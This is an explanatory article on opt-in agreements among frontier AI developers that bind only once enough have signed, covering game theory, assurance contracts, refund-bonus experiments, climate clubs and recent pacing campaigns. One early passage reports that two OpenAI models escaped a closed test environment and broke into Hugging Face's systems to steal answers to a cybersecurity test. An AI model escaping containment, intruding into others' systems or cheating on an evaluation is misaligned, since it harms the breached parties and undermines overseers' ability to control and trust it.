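# Opt-in agreements among AI developers that take effect once enough have signed

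## Why AI developers do not slow down alone, and what a participation threshold changes

An opt-in agreement with a participation threshold is one that parties join one at a time and that binds none of them until a set number or share have joined. Many international treaties work this way. In AI policy, the idea applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and to the states that host them. The aim would be to let them slow down or take costly safety measures together. No agreement among AI developers appears to have had such a threshold so far, so much of the evidence on how one would work comes from treaties, pacts in other industries and experiments.

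### The problem as developers describe it

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

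A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The breach led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

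The open letter had 1,134 signers on launch day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026), and staff of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral had joined. The signers are a small fraction of the companies' workforces. Andrew Trask compared an early count with LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). But they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

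The signers did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down now, and they disagree about whether anyone should. Danny Sawyer of Google, whose comment appears in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than reacting to a crisis in a panic. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, complained that the wording understates the danger. thezvi replies that the softer wording persuaded people to sign. That is probably right, and anyone drafting a binding agreement will face the same problem, because fewer developers will sign an agreement that demands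 more of them.

Anthropic had already reached the same conclusion as the signers about its own conduct. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains this promise, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the reason, which is a "collective action problem". The danger depends on what all developers do, and if the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His remarks also appear in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety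 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional commitments, which are promises to act if named others, or enough others, do the same. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own development until it can. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold itself to a similar standard and accept delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. This comes close to an agreement with a participation threshold, except that Anthropic alone judges whether the condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Counting signatures would at least let everyone see who has promised what.

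An obvious objection is that nothing stops a company from slowing down tomorrow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) makes this point in passing. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose the campaign as a bid for self-serving regulation or an election-season stunt.

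AI developers have slowed a little on their own. OpenAI's summer pause was one case, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had put off training its next model by six weeks. Delays this short do not refute the signers' worry about losing ground to rivals, because a company loses little ground in six weeks. They do suggest that "no company can slow down alone" means that no company can slow down for long without hurting its competitive position. Outsiders cannot easily check how great that harm would be, and the companies have an interest in describing it as large.

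AI companies have not so far used their joint commitments to limit the speed of development. On 29 September, several of their leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its steps as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published earlier that month, proposes a three-step plan that leaves limits on the rate of progress to the second step, which needs the whole industry.

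### Two games that look alike from outside

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the standard name for this predicament, which may be the wrong one. Game theorists distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game, and the two call for different agreements. If two developers can each slow down or race, there are four possible results. The table ranks them for one developer, with 4 as the best.

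| Result for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to slow down if the other slows down, and to race if the other races. Both slowing down and both racing are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other.

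The terms an agreement needs depend on which game the developers are in. In an assurance game, they need little more than confidence, because neither wants to cheat once each believes that the other will slow. In a prisoner's dilemma, that same belief makes cheating more attractive. The agreement then has to change the payoffs, through penalties or member benefits (advantages that only members receive), or make any slowdown at all depend on each party's own signature.

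Developers' public statements cannot settle whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Slowing alone is the worst result in both columns, so "we cannot slow down alone" is true in either game. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals had slowed. A company in an assurance game would make conditional commitments like Anthropic's, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might publish them too, since promises are easy to make.

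Theorists also disagree about whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the case that they do, because a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market if its competitors hold back, and one that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture to advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence and disputes it. It argues that racing increases the racer's own risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than advocates think, and that deciding to race makes rivals more likely to race. If these points hold, racing is not in the racer's own interest.

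In formal models, whether developers gain from slowing down together depends on the size of the danger. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4 a round and the rival earns 0.6. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, and two safe players earn 1 each. Without a risk of disaster, both players do better by being unsafe together, so there is no dilemma. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13% (one minus 59/68), even though the unsafe move still earns more in every round.

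*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β. Profits therefore grow at α − β when both firms race at full speed, and at *g*(α − β) when both pace themselves to match safety knowledge. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, they do better by pacing together once the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate, exceeds that loss of growth. For example, if racing made profits grow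 by 20% a year and safety knowledge advanced at half speed, pacing together would be better once the risk exceeded roughly 10% a year.

In the model, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and racing is no longer stable at high risk. The middle case is effectively an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The firms in the model care only about their own profits; pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

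These results depend on a risk that nobody has measured and that the heads of AI companies disagree about. Some developers may be playing one game and some the other, so it seems prudent to test any proposed agreement on the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma.

### Six developers and a threshold

In a simple example, six equal developers each choose whether to follow a set of safety rules. Each developer that follows them loses 10 and gives all six, itself included, a benefit of 3. If *k* developers follow the rules, each of them ends up with 3*k* − 10 and each of the others with 3*k*.

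| Developers following the rules | Each one that follows them | Each one that does not | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 48 |

A developer that follows the rules alone loses 7, but if all six follow them, each gains 8. However many others already do, a developer that starts following the rules makes itself worse off by 7, because it gives up 10 and gets back only 3 of the benefit it creates. With three others already in, for example, it drops from 9 to 2. This is a six-player prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement all of them stay at zero.

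With a participation threshold of four, nobody has to follow the rules until four developers have signed, so nobody can end up in the rows where followers lose money. If fewer than three others sign, a developer's signature has no effect. If exactly three others sign, its signature brings the agreement into force and the developer gets 2 instead of 0. If four or more others sign, the developer is better off not signing. Four is the lowest threshold that works, since three members would each lose 1.

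The four members get 2 each, while the other two developers get 12 each as free riders, parties that gain from others' restraint without restraining themselves. A fifth developer that joined would cut its own result from 12 to 5, so membership stays at four. And since every developer would rather be one of the two outside than one of the four inside, all six may wait for others to join, in which case the agreement never starts.

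A threshold of six means that no developer can stay out and still benefit from the others slowing down. Once five have signed, the last developer gets 8 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing can never leave a developer worse off than refusing, and every signature is needed. Game theorists would say that the rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in this case one where an early signer risks nothing if the others don't sign. Economists call a pledge on these terms an assurance contract. The drawback is that one refusal stops the whole agreement. The refusal could come from a developer that thinks the danger is overblown or from a holdout, a party that withholds a needed signature to block the deal or to improve its own terms. The other five stand to gain 40 in total, and a holdout could ask for a large part of it.

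The example leaves out differences between developers and the possibility that members break the rules. It also treats the cost of slowing down as fixed, but that cost probably falls as more rivals slow down, because a developer then loses less business to them. If it fell far enough, the six developers would be in an assurance game from the start.

### Three things that sound like the same threshold

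AI companies already use the word "threshold" in another sense. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers a safety duty. One of Anthropic's, for instance, covers models that could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. An agreement could contain both kinds, with the participation threshold determining whether the rules bind anyone and the capability threshold determining when a member has to act on a particular model. The participation threshold is much easier to check, because anyone can count signatures. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its models have come close to some of its capability thresholds, but that it could not say whether they had crossed them.

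A tipping point is the level of membership beyond which each remaining outsider gains by joining. It depends on developers' incentives, so it can differ from the participation threshold, which the agreement's drafters choose. The six-developer example has no tipping point because joining leaves an outsider 7 worse off no matter how many have already joined. To create one, the members would have to offer newcomers a benefit worth more than 7.

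### What a signatory would find in the text

A signatory is a party that has signed; it becomes a member when the agreement enters into force, that is, when the rules begin to bind. In roughly the order in which a signatory would meet them, the parts are these:

1. Who may join: companies, states or both, and how large or advanced a developer must be.
2. The duties: what members must do or refrain from, and which capability thresholds, if any, trigger it.
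3. The threshold and how to count it: a number of signatories, or their coverage, meaning the share of the relevant activity (such as computing power for frontier training) that they control.
4. The start date: when the duties begin once enough parties have signed, at once or after a delay.
5. Later accession: the terms for parties that join after the agreement has opened or entered into force.
6. Suspension: whether the duties stop if membership falls back below the threshold.
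7. Withdrawal: how a member may leave, and how much notice it must give.
8. Expiry: when the agreement ends, and how long signatures stay good if the threshold is never met.

The later items can matter as much as the threshold. In the six-developer example, when the agreement has exactly four members and one leaves, the outcome depends on whether the text has a suspension clause. If it has none and the other three carry on, the leaver's result rises from 2 to 9 and each of the others' falls to −1. If the duties lapse below four members, the leaver's result falls from 2 to 0, which gives it a reason to stay.

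## The case for binding nobody until enough have signed

Developers say that they cannot slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. Supporters of a participation threshold reply that a developer can still promise to slow down if the others do, that it loses nothing if the others refuse, and that the promise would show who is willing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, dismissing the July open letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." A company can answer Sinofsky by pointing to its competitors. That answer doesn't justify refusing a promise that takes effect only if those competitors sign too, so a company that still refuses must have some other reason.

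### Refunds and the streetlight

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about this kind of predicament in 1973, using the example of ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Schelling asked how many people must restrain themselves together for each of them to be better off than if nobody did. In the six-developer example, that number is four.

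The practical difficulty is getting four signatures without exposing whoever signs first. Bagnoli and Lipman studied the simplest solution, a refund, in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). Some neighbours want a streetlight, and each pledges whatever they like. The light goes up if the pledges cover the cost, and otherwise everyone gets their money back.

Suppose the light costs 1 and there are two neighbours, who would each pay up to 0.6 for it. Any pair of pledges that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is stable, because a neighbour who pledges less loses the light. But it is also stable for both to pledge nothing, since neither would pay the whole cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this second outcome by assuming that people allow for small mistakes by others, but not for others pledging more than the light is worth to them. Each neighbour then knows that a pledge below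 0.4 can never get the light built, whereas a larger one might, and costs nothing if it doesn't.

This reasoning holds only if the neighbours also know what the light is worth to each other, which Bagnoli and Lipman concede is a very strong assumption. AI developers know much less than that about their rivals, and they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

Developers can also slow down by different amounts, and refunds work less well when there is more than one possible amount to buy. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights would be best, because the second adds 1.4 in value and 1.3 in cost. But if the two neighbours pledge 2.3 in total, at least one has pledged more than 1. That neighbour can cut their pledge by 1 and lose only the second light, which they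 value at 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting pledges in rounds, one for each extra light, and stopping at the first round that falls short. By the same logic, developers might do better to sign up to one level of restraint at a time, each with its own threshold, than to negotiate a single agreement that offers several.

### Paying signers if the agreement fails

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike before the river floods. A resident might stay home because too few others may turn up, which would waste their work, or because enough may turn up without them. The mayor can remove the first reason by announcing that work will begin only if enough people come to the town hall. The second reason remains, because in Tabarrok's example a resident who helps ends up with 900 and one who free rides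 ends up with 950.

If the mayor instead makes the dike conditional on everybody taking part, nobody can free ride. But a resident who expects even one neighbour to stay at home has no reason to go to the town hall, and has a reason not to if the walk is any trouble. Enough pessimism will therefore leave the town flooded even though everyone wants the dike.

Tabarrok's answer is to pay the signers if too few people sign. A sponsor offers a contract to *N* people. If at least *K* of them accept, each accepter pays a price *S* and the sponsor produces something worth *V* to everyone, including those who refused. If fewer than *K* accept, the sponsor pays each accepter a bonus *F*. When the threshold is the whole group (*K* = *N*) and the good is worth more than its price, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. An accepter gets *V* − *S* if everyone else accepts and *F* if anyone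 doesn't, while a refuser gets nothing in either case. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, so Tabarrok named the arrangement a dominant assurance contract. Later work mostly uses the term "refund bonus".

The next table adds a failure bonus of 1 to the six-developer example. It shows what one developer gets by signing or refusing, depending on how many of the other five sign.

| Others who sign | Threshold of six: sign | Threshold of six: refuse | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: refuse |
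|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

At a threshold of six, signing is the better choice in every row, so a developer doesn't have to predict what its rivals will do. If the threshold is four, signing is better only when the agreement would fail without that developer's signature.

The bonus still helps when the threshold is four. A lone signer now earns 1, so the outcome in which nobody signs is no longer stable. If each developer makes a definite choice, the only stable outcomes have exactly four members, though the bonus doesn't determine which four. Tabarrok proves the equivalent result for any threshold below the whole group.

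Tabarrok also finds that if the sponsor can keep non-signers from using the good, signing is the best choice whatever others do, at any threshold. AI developers cannot exclude non-signers from safety itself, because a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, so they would have to offer some other benefit only to signers.

A sponsor has to guarantee the bonus. In the six-developer example, the most the sponsor could lose is 5, if five developers sign and one refuses, and a successful agreement would be worth 48 to the developers. Real developers would want much more than a token sum, since the bonus has to outweigh the legal work and awkward conversations with investors that signing involves.

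A more awkward problem is that, with a bonus, supporters can't tell from a signature whether a developer is willing to slow down, which is what they hoped to learn. A developer that dislikes the agreement but feels sure it will fail has a reason to sign and collect the money.

The theoretical results are also weaker when the sponsor does not know how much each person values the good. In Tabarrok's example, a large group's valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A profit-seeking sponsor does best by setting the threshold at about half the group, and the contract then succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts will not raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who definitely value the good above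 some minimum. That search should be easier with only a handful of frontier developers, but some of them may not value a slowdown at all.

### What happened in the laboratory

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson concluded that no decentralised price system could supply public goods in the right amounts, because everyone gains by pretending to want them less than they do. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion and says they work in the laboratory.

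Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first test in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. Each person's bonus was proportional to their pledge. In theory, if the bonuses on offer total no more than the good's net value, groups always fund the good and the sponsor never pays. Participants responded to the bonuses in the predicted direction, but they departed from the theory in systematic ways that fit a model in which people make mistakes.

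In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. A funded project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student and about 600 to an average group. Students knew only their own figure. They could pledge as often as they liked, and everyone saw the pledges come in. Each group had two projects to choose from at any time and could fund both.

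With an ordinary refund, the groups funded 74 of 170 projects, or 43.5%. When failed projects paid a bonus of 20% on every pledge, the success rate rose to 60.5%. When only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus, the rate was 67.0%, although the difference between the two bonus schemes could easily be due to chance.

The ordinary assurance contract succeeded only 43.5% of the time, even though every project was worth well over its cost and nobody paid anything if it failed. Failed projects fell short of the target of 300 by 86 on average, and about two students in ten pledged nothing. Without a bonus, groups that began slowly tended not to catch up. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, groups did catch up, but many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some projects failed as a result. An agreement among AI developers would probably need a deadline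 and some reward for signing well before it.

An experiment that Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) comes closer to a threshold of four out of six. In each round, owners of separate assets that are worth more together than apart, such as plots of land, chose whether to accept an offer to sell. The sale went through only if enough accepted, and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. So the bonus seems to help even where signing is not a dominant choice.

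Another approach needs no sponsor and lets each person name their own threshold. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), everyone announces the smallest number of contributors at which they would contribute too. In the six-developer example, a developer that names four or more cannot lose. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people stick to such safe announcements and keep revising them in their own favour, they can settle only on outcomes where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This standard is lenient enough to allow an outcome where four members get 2 each and two free riders get 12 each, because any change that helped all four members would hurt at least one free rider.

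*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the idea to amounts. Each person makes two offers, each to give a certain sum if the total reaches a certain level. A developer could offer a modest cut in its training runs if its rivals give partial support, and a deeper cut if they give full support.

Conditional offers suit the way many people behave. Cason and colleagues cite an analysis of an experiment and its 17 replications, in which 62% of contributors gave more readily when others gave. But these are small games between individuals. The students in the 2021 experiment earned about $26 each, and software collected every pledge that came due. An AI company's board answers to shareholders, and no software will automatically stop the company's training runs when its pledge comes due.

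### From coordinated pausing to Stop the AI Race

Proposals for AI developers to pause together predate this year's campaigns. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too. The first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety standard, which might need to be stricter than the test it failed.

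Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
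| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

They prefer the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. They note that a variant with several auditors creates an odd incentive, since a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

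A capability threshold triggers the pause in this scheme. A participation threshold could easily be added, and Alaga and Schuett give reasons for one. They expect that developers might agree to pause only if their main competitors take part, and they warn that a single developer outside the scheme could cause severe harm.

The campaign group Stop the AI Race kept the mutual condition but dropped the tests. On 21 March 2026 its supporters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with one demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same (Stop The AI Race, 2026). By the next march, on 11 July, the condition had become that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because the protesters wanted something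 specific that somebody could conceivably give them. Marchers in London had made a less conditional request in February, when, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people called on chief executives to support a pause publicly.

At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence drew near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange. By the campaign's account, Dario Amodei said at the same meeting that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. His remark is about how easy a deal between two people would be, and it does not commit Anthropic to anything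 when more developers are competing.

The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, came closest to making the promise the marchers wanted. In a statement that Sloan quotes, it calls for systems that would let developers verify whether others have really stopped. If such systems existed, it says, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is roughly the campaign's condition, but the Institute states an expectation rather than a promise, and the verification systems have to come first.

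In September the chief executives sounded more supportive of pacing AI development. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's essay on pacing, Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. In these statements, none of them promised to pause if the others did. They were also discussing a slower pace, and Amodei was not proposing a halt, as TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* points out. According to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*, he considers a substantial limit on the overall rate of development the hardest kind of international agreement to reach, and one for governments to make.

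One concrete commitment did come out of that week, and it was unconditional. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, whatever other companies did, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Supporters of a threshold can fairly say that letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so it proves little about what companies would do alone when more is at stake, but the conditional promises have still not been made.

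### Researchers instead of companies

Employees might sign an agreement even if their chief executives will not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge for individual researchers. Each signer would agree to stop working on more capable models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab also signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first surveying researchers to find out whether they would sign any version. A website would then show the running total for each lab, with the labs' names disguised, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect.

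This pledge can put pressure on AI companies because they still depend on their researchers, which may not be true for much longer if AI takes over more of the research. Researchers who walk out also take a considerable personal risk. A company could dismiss them, and foreign staff on common US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

The requirement of *N* signers at every lab is demanding. Only 62 of the July open letter's first-day signers came from Meta. If that letter had been the pledge, any *N* above 62 would have kept it from taking effect, no matter how many people signed at Anthropic. The letter did not even ask anyone to stop work. The proposal's provisional list of labs also includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face trouble with their government as well as their employer.

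### How much a conditional promise is worth

The campaign's wording creates a similar difficulty for companies. "Every other major lab" gives each major lab a veto, as in treaties that cannot take effect without certain named states. SFist, a San Francisco news site, objected in March that the demand would require every Chinese company to agree, which it thought impossible. The word "major" in the July version shortens the list but leaves its members unspecified, so a company that didn't want to comply could point to almost any lab still training models.

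Supporters still have a good reason to require every developer to sign, because any lower threshold leaves room for a free rider. In the six-developer example, with a threshold of five, the agreement would take effect despite one refusal, but it would reward the refuser with 15. Unanimity is also politically useful, because if all but one of the labs have signed, everyone knows which one to pressure. This might work on an American company with customers and staff who care, but it would probably work less well on a lab whose government wants it to keep going.

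I doubt that "credibly" can carry the weight that the campaign puts on it.

 

Nobody has said who would judge whether a lab had credibly paused, or on what evidence. If each chief executive is the judge, one who would rather not pause can always say the others' pauses aren't credible, and nobody could show that the promise had been broken. Anthropic's conditional commitments of February 2026 have the same weakness. Naming a judge in advance would fix this. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor could do the job, since it would already have access to every member's models. However, they expect developers to hesitate to give one auditor so much power.

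The other weakness is that a developer risks very little by signing if it doesn't expect the agreement to take effect. Suppose that one of the six developers thinks the danger is exaggerated and would lose 20 if the agreement took effect. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of that, its expected loss from signing is 0.2, and a day of good publicity might be worth more. Nobody could tell its signature from that of a developer that intends to comply. If the chance were 50%, its expected loss would be 10, and it would probably not sign. Early signatures are therefore weak evidence of commitment, and later ones are stronger evidence provided that signers cannot withdraw as the threshold approaches. If they can, the unwilling developer will sign early for the publicity and withdraw before the agreement takes effect.

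A conditional agreement makes refusals more informative. If a company says that only competition keeps it from slowing down, but declines a promise that would bind it only if its competitors were bound too, it has to explain why. It may have respectable reasons, such as legal advice about agreements between competitors or doubts about whether anyone could check on the others. The drafters could then try to address those reasons.

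A developer could make its promise more convincing by putting it in a contract with a large penalty. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a legally binding agreement to pause, and they added that a developer that had signed could still pay the penalty and carry on. Hassabis's "I think so" carried no penalty, and he said it in answer to a hypothetical question at a time when no other lab had offered to pause.

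## The case for starting with a willing few and growing

No head of a frontier developer has promised to pause if all the others do, and an agreement that needs every signature may never take effect. An alternative is to start with the few companies that are willing now. The threshold would be low, the rules would bind the founders as soon as they signed, and other companies would join later because membership was worth having.

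Getting others to join is the hard part. In the six-developer example with a threshold of four, an outsider would lose 7 by joining, so the group stays at four. The founders have to give outsiders a reason to join, and economists who study clubs have studied what that reason could be.

### How clubs attract members

James Buchanan, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), studied groups that share the cost of something and can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. A fenced swimming pool is a standard example. AI developers can't restrict the benefits of safety to members, so their club would need some other benefit to withhold from outsiders, or a way to penalise outsiders.

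The Nobel-winning climate economist William Nordhaus modelled penalties for countries that stay out of a climate agreement in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, much as a developer does when it slows down. In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price at home and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its only purpose is to make staying out expensive.

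Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survives at any of these prices, and each region makes only the small cuts that are in its own interest. At $25 a ton, nearly all the regions join with a tariff of a few percent. At $50, that takes a tariff of roughly 5% or more, and at $100 even a 10% tariff leaves participation well short of full. Higher carbon prices need higher tariffs because they make joining much more expensive but barely change the penalty that a given tariff imposes for staying out.

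The threat is believable in the model because a small tariff benefits the countries that charge it. But Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and nobody has tried the full scheme. The G7 countries launched a Climate Club in December 2022 without the penalty tariff, which the model relies on to get countries to join.

### A benefit worth more than 7

A member benefit can have the same effect as a tariff. Suppose that once four of the six developers have brought the agreement into force, each member also receives something worth 8 that outsiders can't get.

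| Members already in | Outsider stays out | Outsider joins, no benefit | Outsider joins, benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 16 |

The fifth and sixth developers now each gain 1 by joining. Neither would join if the benefit were 6. Real developers have different costs, so they would probably join one by one as the benefit rose.

The benefit also makes the agreement easier to start. Without it, all six developers may delay signing in the hope of free-riding on the others. No developer gains by waiting if the benefit leaves it better off inside the agreement than outside whenever the agreement is in force.

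A penalty of 8 on outsiders would also bring in the last two developers, since only the gap between members and outsiders affects their choice. But everyone would then end up with 8 instead of 16. The two developers that would otherwise have received 12 as free riders would be worse off, so they would probably fight the penalty.

Somebody has to supply the benefit. If it were cash, giving 8 to each of six members would cost 48, which is everything that the six gain between them by following the rules. A government might still think that a good bargain, because the example leaves out the benefit to the public. Otherwise, the founders need something that is cheap to give and valuable to receive. (A benefit could also become more valuable as membership grows, which would change how many founders the club needs.)

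### What AI developers have to offer

Some of the obvious candidates exist already, but hardly any of them depend on a company slowing down.

| Possible member benefit | What exists today |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Developers publish much of it, free to everyone |
| Incident and threat reports | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange some of this information |
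| Government contracts | Governments buy AI models, but none appears to require suppliers to join a pacing agreement |
| Advanced chips | The US restricts exports to China, on the basis of the buyer's country and not its safety record |
| Insurance | Some insurers cover losses caused by AI, but none appears to offer better terms to members of a pacing agreement |
| Liability protection | None for pacing; a US statute gives joint research partial protection from antitrust claims |

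The statute in the last row is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies thinking of joining such an agreement, the law firm Holland & Knight considers the act too narrow to cover a joint slowdown. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), antitrust concerns also make it harder for competitors to share safety work.

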